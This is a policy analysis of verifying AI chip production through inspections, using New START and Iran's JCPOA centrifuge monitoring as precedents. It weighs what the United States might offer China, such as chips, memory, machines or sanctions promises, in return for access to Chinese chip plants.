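On 29 December 2009, Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, said that the United States was building missile defences and Russia was not. He argued that the Americans should provide data on those defences in return for data on Russia's offensive missiles. Iran, by contrast, later accepted closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief.

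The demand made sense as an attempt to equalise what each side learned. Russia already knew the American missiles well, so it asked for data on missile defences, which it knew less about and which could affect its security. Data on new Russian missiles might also have helped American engineers design defences against them. But missile defence data could have helped Russia get past American defences, and American officials refused to include it in the treaty's data exchange.

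New START's preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons were related, but the treaty did not require the United States to share missile defence data. The two sides were to share telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each could choose which of its own launches to include. Russia could therefore share recordings from its older missiles and withhold those from its newest. This probably made the two sides' gains more equal, mainly by reducing what the United States learned.

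## Iran's centrifuge workshops and sanctions relief

In 2015 Iran agreed to let international inspectors monitor the workshops that made parts for its uranium centrifuges. In return, six powers, including the United States and China, agreed to lift sanctions on it, but Iran gained no right to inspect anyone else's plants. The United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018, Iran shut down the monitoring in stages, and by late 2026 inspectors could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

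### Why inspectors counted centrifuge parts

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. Uranium enriched to a few percent can fuel a power station, and at about 90% it is suitable for a bomb. A centrifuge plant can be fairly small and needs little electricity, so satellites may miss one.

Ordinary nuclear inspections, which most countries accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly follow uranium and plutonium. A workshop that makes empty rotors has neither. The 2015 agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), added 20 years of monitoring for these workshops. Under the JCPOA's *Annex I*, Iran had to:

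- give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints used in some rotors
- let inspectors count and number every one, and report any changes
- declare every site and machine used to make them
- let the agency monitor those machines continuously.

A hidden enrichment plant would need rotors, so inspectors could look for any that had gone missing:

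missing rotors = starting inventory + production − installed − stored − broken

If inspectors could always account for every centrifuge made in Iran's known workshops, Iran could equip a hidden plant only by running a hidden workshop too. Inspectors could track chips in almost the same way, since a secret data centre would be useless without them.

Counting rotors was easier because Iran was supposed to make hardly any. It could keep 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, at its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and had to put the surplus into monitored storage. Iran could replace a broken machine from storage once the agency had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500. A batch of unexplained new rotors would have been suspicious in itself. At a busy chip plant, by contrast, inspectors would have to notice a few missing boxes among many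 legitimate shipments.

The starting inventory was the weak point because the agency could not check that Iran had declared all its tubes and bellows. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini noted in *Implementation Day Report* that Iran only had to state how many it had and let inspectors count them. A chip agreement would have the same difficulty with chips made before inspections began.

Iran could also delay a visit to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days. It had 14 days to reach an arrangement with the agency. A commission of the deal's members then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. The delay was tolerable partly because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find after the equipment is gone. AI chips would leave no such traces in a warehouse, so chip inspectors would need to get in much faster.

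### What Iran received and when

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the whole deal, including some wider inspections, at €10.4 million a year. That was a small expense compared with the sanctions relief Iran received under the deal.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which includes the text of the deal, lists the sanctions relief but gives no total value. The Security Council would end its earlier sanctions resolutions. The European Union would let its companies buy Iranian oil and gas again and do business with Iranian banks and shipping firms. The United States would stop punishing foreign companies for most such business and would permit sales of passenger aircraft to Iran.

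The JCPOA's *Annex V* set the order of events:

1. The deal came into effect 90 days after the Security Council endorsed it in July 2015. The European Union and the United States then prepared the legal documents for lifting sanctions, but these did not yet apply.
2. Iran dismantled much of its enrichment equipment, reduced its uranium stockpile and filled the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. It also handed over its inventory of centrifuge parts and declared its workshops.
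3. When the agency had verified these steps, the sanctions relief took effect.
4. Up to eight years after the deal came into effect, the American government would ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws. Until then, the relief from those laws depended on presidential waivers.

On 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) that Iran had done its part, including the inventory and the list of workshops. Sanctions relief began the same day, according to *Nuclear Agreement*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

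The exchange was formally simultaneous, but Iran had already made its disclosures before it received anything. This protected the powers from granting sanctions relief in return for a promise. It also meant Iran had permanently given up information in return for waivers that a president could cancel.

The UN sanctions were easy to restore too. If a member of the deal complained of a serious Iranian breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring them back by complaining and then using its veto. Iran had no similar power and could respond only by no longer keeping its own commitments, as it warned in the deal's text that it would.

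### How inspectors lost count

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and American participation ended the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*. Iran kept its nuclear commitments for another year, then began dropping them one by one. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out the rest.

The cameras in the workshops kept running at first. Iran and the agency agreed that the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and that inspectors would see them if the deal was revived. The arrangement preserved the production record and gave Iran something to bargain with.

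In June 2021 an attack damaged the workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, and some of the IAEA's recordings were lost. Iran took the agency's cameras down, and its nuclear chief presented the removal as a response to the powers breaking their promises (Karimi and DeBre, *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*). The agency installed new cameras in December but could not rule out production at the workshop in the meantime. In January 2022 Iran moved production of rotor tubes and bellows from Karaj to a new workshop in Isfahan, where the agency installed cameras but could not see their recordings (IAEA 2022).

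The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group, thought the gap at Karaj cast doubt on whether the agency could tell if Iran had diverted centrifuge parts.

In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all its monitoring equipment installed under the deal, including 27 cameras. According to its June report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within three to four weeks, but the equipment was not put back in that time.

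By November the agency was much less hopeful. In another report with the same title (2022), it said that any new baseline would be slow to establish and uncertain, and that the uncertainty was growing. Even if Iran cooperated fully, the agency would struggle to confirm what Iran had made while the cameras were gone. In September 2025 the IAEA concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had produced.

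Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025. Just before the war that month, the plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed. Inspectors could count those machines, but not any that Iran had built and put somewhere else.

This gap became more serious on 12 June 2025, when Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. With a complete record of rotors, it could at least have worked out the maximum number of centrifuges that might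 be there.

Some centrifuges probably survived the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* lists as an open question how many centrifuges Iran built before the war but never installed.

UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used the Security Council's procedure for restoring them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that the agency could give no information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges because it had had no access to the workshops since February 2021. During the period the report covers, inspectors visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran had told the agency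 in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections incompatible with its security.

In November the IAEA encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

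### What each side could take back

Both sides could reverse much of what they had done under the deal, but not all of it.

| Concession | Made by | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| American sanctions waivers | United States | Yes, by presidential decision |
| End of UN sanctions | Security Council | Yes, about 30 days after a complaint |
| Income from trade while sanctions were lifted | The powers | No |
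| Putting surplus centrifuges in storage | Iran | Yes, by reinstalling them |
| Cameras in the workshops | Iran | Yes, by removing them |
| Inventory of parts and list of workshops | Iran | No |

The last row could worry Chinese officials. In June 2025 Israel bombed centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that the IAEA had once monitored. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying of the one in Isfahan, "We know this facility well." Grossi did not suggest that Israel had found the workshops through the agency, and Israeli intelligence may have known about them anyway. But Iran could not make their locations secret again after the deal collapsed.

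For China, new export controls are a more likely danger than bombing. American officials could keep using a list of the foreign machines in Chinese fabs after an agreement ended, and Washington could easily cancel any export licences it had offered in return.

Some disclosures lose their value quickly, however. Iran's 2016 inventory was little help in estimating its centrifuges in 2025, and the list of workshops became less complete when Iran opened new ones. A count of the chips a Chinese plant made last March would also soon be out of date, but a list of machines the plant expected to use for ten years could guide American sanctions for most of that time. China would therefore risk less by disclosing production counts than equipment. That would favour inspections at the exits of packaging plants, like those at the Soviet missile factory, over an inventory of every chipmaking machine.

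Iran kept some benefits of the deal. It did not have to return what it had earned while sanctions were lifted, and the Security Council's resolution partly protected contracts signed before UN sanctions returned. Washington also lost something by leaving. By June 2025 Iran had more than three times as many centrifuges installed as the deal had allowed, and the agency had lost the production record obtained in exchange for sanctions relief.

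### How a gap stays in the count

Suppose inspectors know that a country has exactly 10,000 centrifuges. The country then removes the inspectors' cameras for a year, during which its workshops could make from 0 to 500 centrifuges a month. After the cameras return, the workshops make 300 a month, and inspectors count every one.

| | Fewest possible | Most possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras removed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
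| Cameras return after a year | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| Two years later | 17,200 | 23,200 | 6,000 |

Two years of perfect monitoring do not reduce the difference between the low and high estimates. The percentage error falls from about 23% either side of the midpoint to 15%, but only because the total has grown. The country could still have 6,000 centrifuges in a hidden plant, more than the 5,060 the deal let Iran keep at Natanz.

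Inspectors could narrow the range by finding some of the missing machines. If they found 2,000 that the workshops had made during the gap, at most 4,000 could be hidden. They could also study the workshops' records or purchases of materials. The agency hoped to do this in Iran and to use the sealed recordings from before June 2022. But it had stored some of the recordings at the workshops in Isfahan and at the Tehran Research Centre. Bombs later hit a workshop in Isfahan and a building at the Tehran centre, so some of the evidence may no longer exist. Keeping encrypted copies in another country would have been safer.

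A gap in chip monitoring would probably be easier to narrow, at least while Chinese companies depended on memory and equipment from foreign suppliers that kept their own records. The gap might also matter less over time. Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can't tell whether it has another 500,000, or 25% more. After two years, those 500,000 would equal only 4% of the known stock if it grew 2.5-fold a year, but 12.5% if an agreement held production to 1 million a year.

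### Why China is in a stronger position

Iran was the weaker party in the 2015 nuclear deal. Sanctions had cut it off from much of the world's banking system and many buyers of its oil, and the Security Council had ordered it to stop enriching uranium. As a non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran was already legally obliged to accept some of the inspections the other powers wanted, and they offered sanctions relief in exchange for more. China has no comparable duty to open its chip plants.

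The powers that negotiated with Iran could also enforce the deal in ways that would not work against China. China can veto any Security Council resolution that orders it to admit inspectors or imposes sanctions on it. The commission that handled disputes over access in Iran had eight members and could decide by five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. In an agreement between only the United States and China, neither country could outvote the other. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the Iran deal also states that the deal sets no precedent for any other country.

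Iran lost little by giving up reciprocity, since it had no particular need to count American centrifuges. China would have much more reason to want access to the plants that make American-designed chips, because its uncertainty about Nvidia's output is large in absolute terms. If China accepted one-sided inspections, that uncertainty would remain, so the compensation would have to cover both the uncertainty and the secrets China gave away.

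The arrangement's limits on inspectors might suit China better. The inspectors worked for the IAEA, and Iran generally had to accept inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans. The deal also limited access requests to what was necessary and asked the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Washington received the agency's findings without sending its own officials into the workshops. An international body could likewise inspect Chinese chip plants and report the number of chips but not who had supplied the memory or machines.

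China would still have to decide whether to trust the United States to keep its side of the agreement. China helped negotiate the Iran nuclear deal and was still a party to it when the United States left, so its diplomats would have good reason to ask for something that a later American president could not take away.

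## Proposals to pay China for access

China would probably reveal more secrets than the United States would if both opened their chip plants to inspectors, so Washington may have to offer something in return. American-designed chips and foreign memory look like the most practical things to offer, because the sellers know how much they have delivered and can stop deliveries if inspectors lose access. Chipmaking machines would be riskier, since China could keep using them for years after an agreement ended.

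### What the 2025 draft treaty offers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out terms for opening both countries' chip plants to inspection. The researchers want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until developers can build it safely.

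The production rules apply to every member. A technical body would coordinate monitoring at fabs, memory factories and packaging plants, and track each new chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council overseeing this body, and each could veto its decisions.

These shared rules would affect the two countries differently. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which would help China most, since American companies have little need for Huawei's chips. Both countries would have to consent to sales of machines for making AI chips. China could block new machines for plants in Arizona, but an American veto would probably do more harm to China, whose plants are further behind. The MIRI researchers are stricter about machines than about chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years,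 whereas a country could use the machines to build up its own chip industry and then leave the agreement.

The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, but doesn't make clear whether SMIC could still develop processes that TSMC already uses. If SMIC couldn't, China would be stuck with its present disadvantage, much as Wu argues it was under the nuclear test ban.

The council could also cap yearly chip production, but the draft does not divide the cap between countries. Every council decision needs both governments' agreement, so China could refuse any cap until it got a share it liked.

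China's largest gain would be access to American AI companies. Under the draft treaty, inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before anyone started a training run of more than 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. Both governments could interview AI researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities, and China would then also learn about TSMC's output.

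The MIRI researchers describe the right to make and own AI chips as an incentive to join the agreement. They do not set a separate price for access to chip plants, but two other provisions could affect what China would ask in return for it. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments, so if monitors at a Huawei packaging plant recorded who had made the memory, Washington would find out. But a challenge inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either China or the United States could veto a visit to one of its own suspected sites.

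### The talks in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May meeting, the US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

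Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The two sides did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,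 2026).

These results concern incidents, testing and human control, none of which involves counting chips. In the MIRI researchers' possible path to their treaty, the two governments set up secure communication channels before they negotiate production monitoring, so the new incident channel could be an early step. The two governments might equally want to go no further. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. A payment could compensate China for inspections, but China would have no reason to sell access unless it also wanted a limit or wanted the payment more than it disliked a limit.

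### Five possible payments

Negotiators could consider offering China at least five incentives in exchange for access to its chip plants. The reported results of the talks do not show that any of them was offered for this purpose.

| Payment | Does China value it? | Can it come in stages? | Can Washington take it back? | Does it weaken the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | Its companies do; its government may not | Yes, by shipment | Only future shipments | Yes, unless they count towards it |
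| Chipmaking machines | Probably a great deal | Yes, by machine | Only parts and repairs | Yes, for many years |
| Higher permitted output | Yes, once China can use it | Yes, by year | Yes, but not the chips already made | Yes, unless American output falls |
| No sanctions based on findings | Yes, if Beijing believes it | Yes, by plant | Yes, at any time | No |
| Access to American data centres and laboratories | Probably a great deal | Yes, by site | Access, but not what inspectors learned | Only if training methods leak |

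### The H200 licences

The United States has already approved sales of powerful chips to China, though not in return for inspections. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 his administration began reviewing export applications one by one, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The administration cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

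The licences allowed sales of about 750,000 H200 chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing power, so this is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or 85% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

In July an American trade official said that very few of the chips had gone to China and Hong Kong, and in September Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking them. Nvidia then announced that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Perhaps most deliveries came late in the quarter, or Nvidia recorded some sales before the chips cleared customs. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

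Chinese companies evidently wanted the chips, since they were buying them despite a 25% levy, which the US government collected by routing the chips through the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The Chinese government seems to have been less keen, perhaps because it wanted to protect Huawei's sales or avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. The Chinese government's view matters more than the companies' because it would decide whether to admit inspectors.

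The licences also show how easily a payment in chips could fail. Washington can refuse a licence, Beijing can hold the chips at the border, and Nvidia can decide not to sell. A treaty would therefore have to guarantee deliveries, not just licences, and the American government might have to buy the chips itself to be sure of delivering them. It could also make the chips cheaper by dropping the levy, which at 25% of $2.4 billion would have been $600 million in one quarter.

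### How exported chips affect the count

Exported chips would enlarge China's stock, but they would be much easier to count than Huawei's. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices for Hopper chips, $22,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 H200s. If Nvidia raised its prices by 25% to cover the levy, the number would fall to 64,000 to 87,000. Even for an outsider with only one revenue figure, the highest of these estimates is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with the factor of four assumed for Huawei's output in the earlier example. American officials could count the chips far more accurately, since they have the licences and can inspect the chips as they pass through the United States.

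Those records would cover only licensed chips. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, when very few licensed H200s had arrived. If both claims are right, nearly all of those chips were other models or entered China without a licence.

Suppose Nvidia delivered all 750,000 H200s in the same year that Huawei made 880,000 H100-equivalents, and American officials knew Huawei's output only to within a factor of two.

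| | Huawei's chips alone | With 750,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 1.63 million |
| Range | 440,000–1.76 million | 1.19–2.51 million |
| Possible excess over the estimate | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| Excess as a percentage | 100% | 54% |

The percentage error falls by almost half, but only because the total is larger. Huawei could still be making 880,000 more H100-equivalents than Washington thought. The exports would reduce that uncertainty only if they replaced some of Huawei's production, which is unlikely while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. The United States would therefore still need to inspect China's plants even if it sold China chips.

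The exports look more reasonable as a payment for inspections. If inspectors could count Huawei's output to within 5%, the possible excess would fall from 880,000 chips to 44,000. Washington would have supplied 750,000 known chips to rule out about 836,000 possible hidden ones. Known chips are less dangerous if somebody monitors their use. Without monitoring, the 750,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 39 days at 40% of full speed. China might also accept a much smaller payment.

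The effect of imported chips on the limit depends on how negotiators write it. Suppose the limit let China add 2 million H100-equivalents a year, and China imported 750,000. If imports counted towards the limit, China could make another 1.25 million itself. If they did not, it could add 2.75 million in total.

Nvidia could deliver the chips in instalments, for example a quarter of them after each three months in which inspectors had full access. If China expelled the inspectors after six months, it would keep 375,000 chips and the United States would have half a year of production counts. Production counts soon go out of date, so the United States would have to keep paying for new ones and China would have to keep providing them.

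Washington could not take back chips it had already delivered. The draft treaty would require a country that left to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, but nobody could easily force China to comply. The MIRI researchers also suggest locks that would stop a chip working unless several countries kept renewing its licence. They cite an estimate that reasonably secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop.

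A simpler arrangement would be to keep the chips in a third country and let Chinese companies rent them over the internet. The host could count the chips exactly and switch them off if China stopped inspections. China would probably value rented chips less, because its companies would have to send their data abroad. In November 2026, however, Washington was tightening limits on Chinese companies' access to computing overseas, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026).

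### Machines and memory

Letting China buy better chipmaking machines would probably be worth more to Beijing than letting it buy chips, because Beijing wants an industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Selling the machines would also weaken a limit more than selling chips would. Suppose the machines let SMIC make another 10,000 advanced wafers a month, all for Huawei's 910C. At the yields in the earlier example, those 120,000 wafers a year would produce about 691,000 chips, or 532,000 H100-equivalents.

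If China had enough memory for them, these chips would provide more computing power than a single delivery of 750,000 H200s after about 17 months, and production would continue after that. But if only a tenth of the wafers were used for AI chips, the extra output would be about 53,000 H100-equivalents a year. Washington could not know how much it had given China unless inspectors could see what SMIC was printing on the wafers.

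To address this problem, the draft treaty would restrict machines for making AI chips but let members trade machines for making other advanced chips. This distinction would be hard to apply to SMIC, which makes phone processors and AI chips on the same production lines.

Foreign suppliers could stop sending spare parts and engineers if China expelled inspectors, but the machines might keep working for a long time without that support. The United States also could not offer the most advanced lithography machines by itself, because ASML, which makes them, is Dutch and the Netherlands would have to agree.

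High-bandwidth memory may be a better thing to offer China for access. Patel and colleagues reported that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on this memory, which is unusually direct evidence of what China wants. A million stacks would be enough for about 100,000 finished 910Cs. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would know how many stacks they had sold, so American officials could calculate the maximum number of chips each shipment could add. They would still need inspections to count chips that used Chinese high-bandwidth memory or none at all.

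A legal supply would also give Huawei less reason to buy smuggled memory. Inspectors at its packaging plants would then find fewer suppliers for Washington to punish, so China would have less to lose from the inspections. But the South Korean government would have to cooperate, and Huawei could use the same memory in more powerful chips as its designs improved.

### A larger permitted output for China

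An agreement that froze both countries' output at the 2026 level would leave Nvidia making about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, so Chinese leaders would have good reason to reject it. The United States could instead offer to let China's output grow in return for access to Chinese chip plants.

If China were permitted to produce 3 million H100-equivalents a year, it could not use most of that allowance at first. The offer would be more attractive if it came with memory or imported chips, or if Beijing expected its own industry to grow quickly. A larger allowance would also increase the absolute error of inspections. An error of 5% on 3 million is 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the error on Huawei's present output.

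China's permitted output could rise from 880,000 to 3 million without increasing the two countries' combined output if Nvidia's were lowered by the same amount, which would cut Nvidia's production by about 9%. This would follow the same principle as Chinese diplomats' demand that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals make cuts first, but American companies would object.

China's permitted output could rise each year as long as inspectors had full access. But under the draft treaty's voting rules, the United States could not lower that limit without China's consent. Negotiators could avoid this by making each increase expire after a year unless both sides renewed it. If an increase expired, China could no longer legally make the additional chips, but it would keep those it had already made.

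### A promise not to use findings for sanctions

A promise not to use inspectors' findings to tighten export controls would directly address one of China's main reasons for refusing inspection, without giving China more computing power.

Beijing would have trouble checking such a promise. If Washington put a memory supplier on its sanctions list a month after inspectors had visited Huawei, American officials could say they had learned the supplier's name from an informant. They might be telling the truth, but they could not prove it without exposing the informant.

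A broader promise would be easier to check. Washington could agree not to impose new sanctions on an inspected plant or its suppliers, however it learned about them. The United States publishes its sanctions lists, so Beijing would know at once if Washington broke the promise. But the promise would also protect smugglers who supplied an inspected plant from new sanctions.

An amnesty for parts already in China might be a reasonable compromise. China would declare its stocks of foreign dies and memory by a set date, and the United States would not punish anyone for supplying them. Anything that arrived later without a licence could still lead to sanctions. The declarations would also help with the count, because they would cover parts in warehouses.

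A later president could cancel any of these promises, and Congress could pass sanctions of its own. China would be safer if inspectors never recorded suppliers' names. An international inspectorate could report only the number and type of chips, but the draft treaty would have to drop its rule that both governments receive everything.

### Access to American data centres and laboratories

Washington could also offer China a different kind of access in return. Russia sought a similar exchange when it asked for missile defence data in return for missile test data. China can already estimate Nvidia's sales fairly well, so it may care more about where the chips are and what American companies are doing with them.

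The two governments could begin by counting chips at a few large data centres. Inspectors could do this almost immediately with existing technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements. They could then visit more sites if China gave similar access to its chip plants. The counts would not add to China's computing power, and they would help Beijing check that the United States was keeping to its own limit.

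Access to laboratories would be much more sensitive. The MIRI researchers cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If Chinese inspectors learned a year's worth of American methods that China did not already have, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents could do the training work of 2.6 million while China stayed within its chip limit. Ending the visits afterward would not remove that knowledge.

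Technical tools may eventually reduce this risk. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes systems that would let outsiders check narrow claims, such as that a group of chips is running models rather than training them, while the company keeps its models and data private. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that would repeat some of a data centre's calculations to confirm what the centre had been doing. A government-funded team at Lucid Computing, another firm, is trying to defeat such checks on racks of H100 servers and publishes both its successes and its failures. Both firms have an interest in the idea succeeding, and a rack is a very small part of a data centre. For now, Washington could offer chip counts at much less risk than access to laboratories.

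### Objections from American sceptics

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued against any such deal in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to cheat because they think American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

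Paying in instalments would limit US losses if inspectors caught China cheating. It would help much less if China cheated at a secret site while collecting payments for honest counts at other sites. Any payment in chips should therefore be small enough that the United States could tolerate losing it.

Dodge and Hochberg also think that China would gain by slowing everyone down, because it is behind in AI models and chips. But a cap at present levels would preserve the large American lead in chips, while giving China chips or memory in exchange for access could shrink it. If 750,000 of Nvidia's chips went to China, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would fall from about 26 to 1 to about 14 to 1, counting the rest of Nvidia's output as American. Memory for 100,000 910Cs would reduce it only to about 24 to 1.

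Their objection to verification is weaker for chip plants. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email, with no change that an inspector could see. That makes it hard to check how a model is used, but inspectors can still count chips as they leave a packaging plant.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, machines and computing services as broadly as possible, rather than seek an agreement. They admit that existing controls leak, and cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If that hold weakens so quickly, Washington may get more in return for easing some controls now than it would later. That does not justify selling machines, because they could help China escape the remaining controls sooner.

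Export controls also leave the United States without a reliable count of China's own production. If officials do not know how many chips Huawei makes, they cannot easily tell how well the controls are working.

### The case for strictly equal access

Another objection is that neither side should pay, because each would be giving the other the same rights. Since China gained more than the United States in absolute terms in the earlier example, the United States could ask China to pay.

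This argument works only if Chinese inspectors can visit packaging plants in Taiwan. It also leaves out the other secrets that inspectors would learn. Beijing could value a better count of Nvidia's chips and still decide that getting one is not worth exposing Huawei's suppliers.

Setting a fair price would be difficult too. The value of inspections to the United States depends on what American intelligence already knows, which officials would not reveal to China. China would have good reason to exaggerate the harm that inspectors could do. The two governments could agree on a price without agreeing on these values, but if both bluffed, they could fail to reach a deal that would have helped them both.

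Payments could also make inspections less stable. If Nvidia delivered chips late or Washington suspended licences in an unrelated trade dispute, China could respond by closing its plants to inspectors. The stalled H200 deliveries suggest this risk is serious. Equal access would avoid it, since each side would open its own plants in exchange for access to the other's and could withdraw that access if the other did. If negotiators did use payments, they could reduce the risk by placing memory or chips in a third country before inspections began and having a neutral body release them as China met its obligations.

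Other countries might also learn that they can gain from secrecy. If China received chips for opening its plants, South Korea and Taiwan could reasonably ask for compensation too, having opened theirs for nothing. Offering the same trade terms to every country that accepted inspections, as the draft treaty does for chips, would answer that complaint. China would still benefit most, because American export controls now restrict it most heavily.
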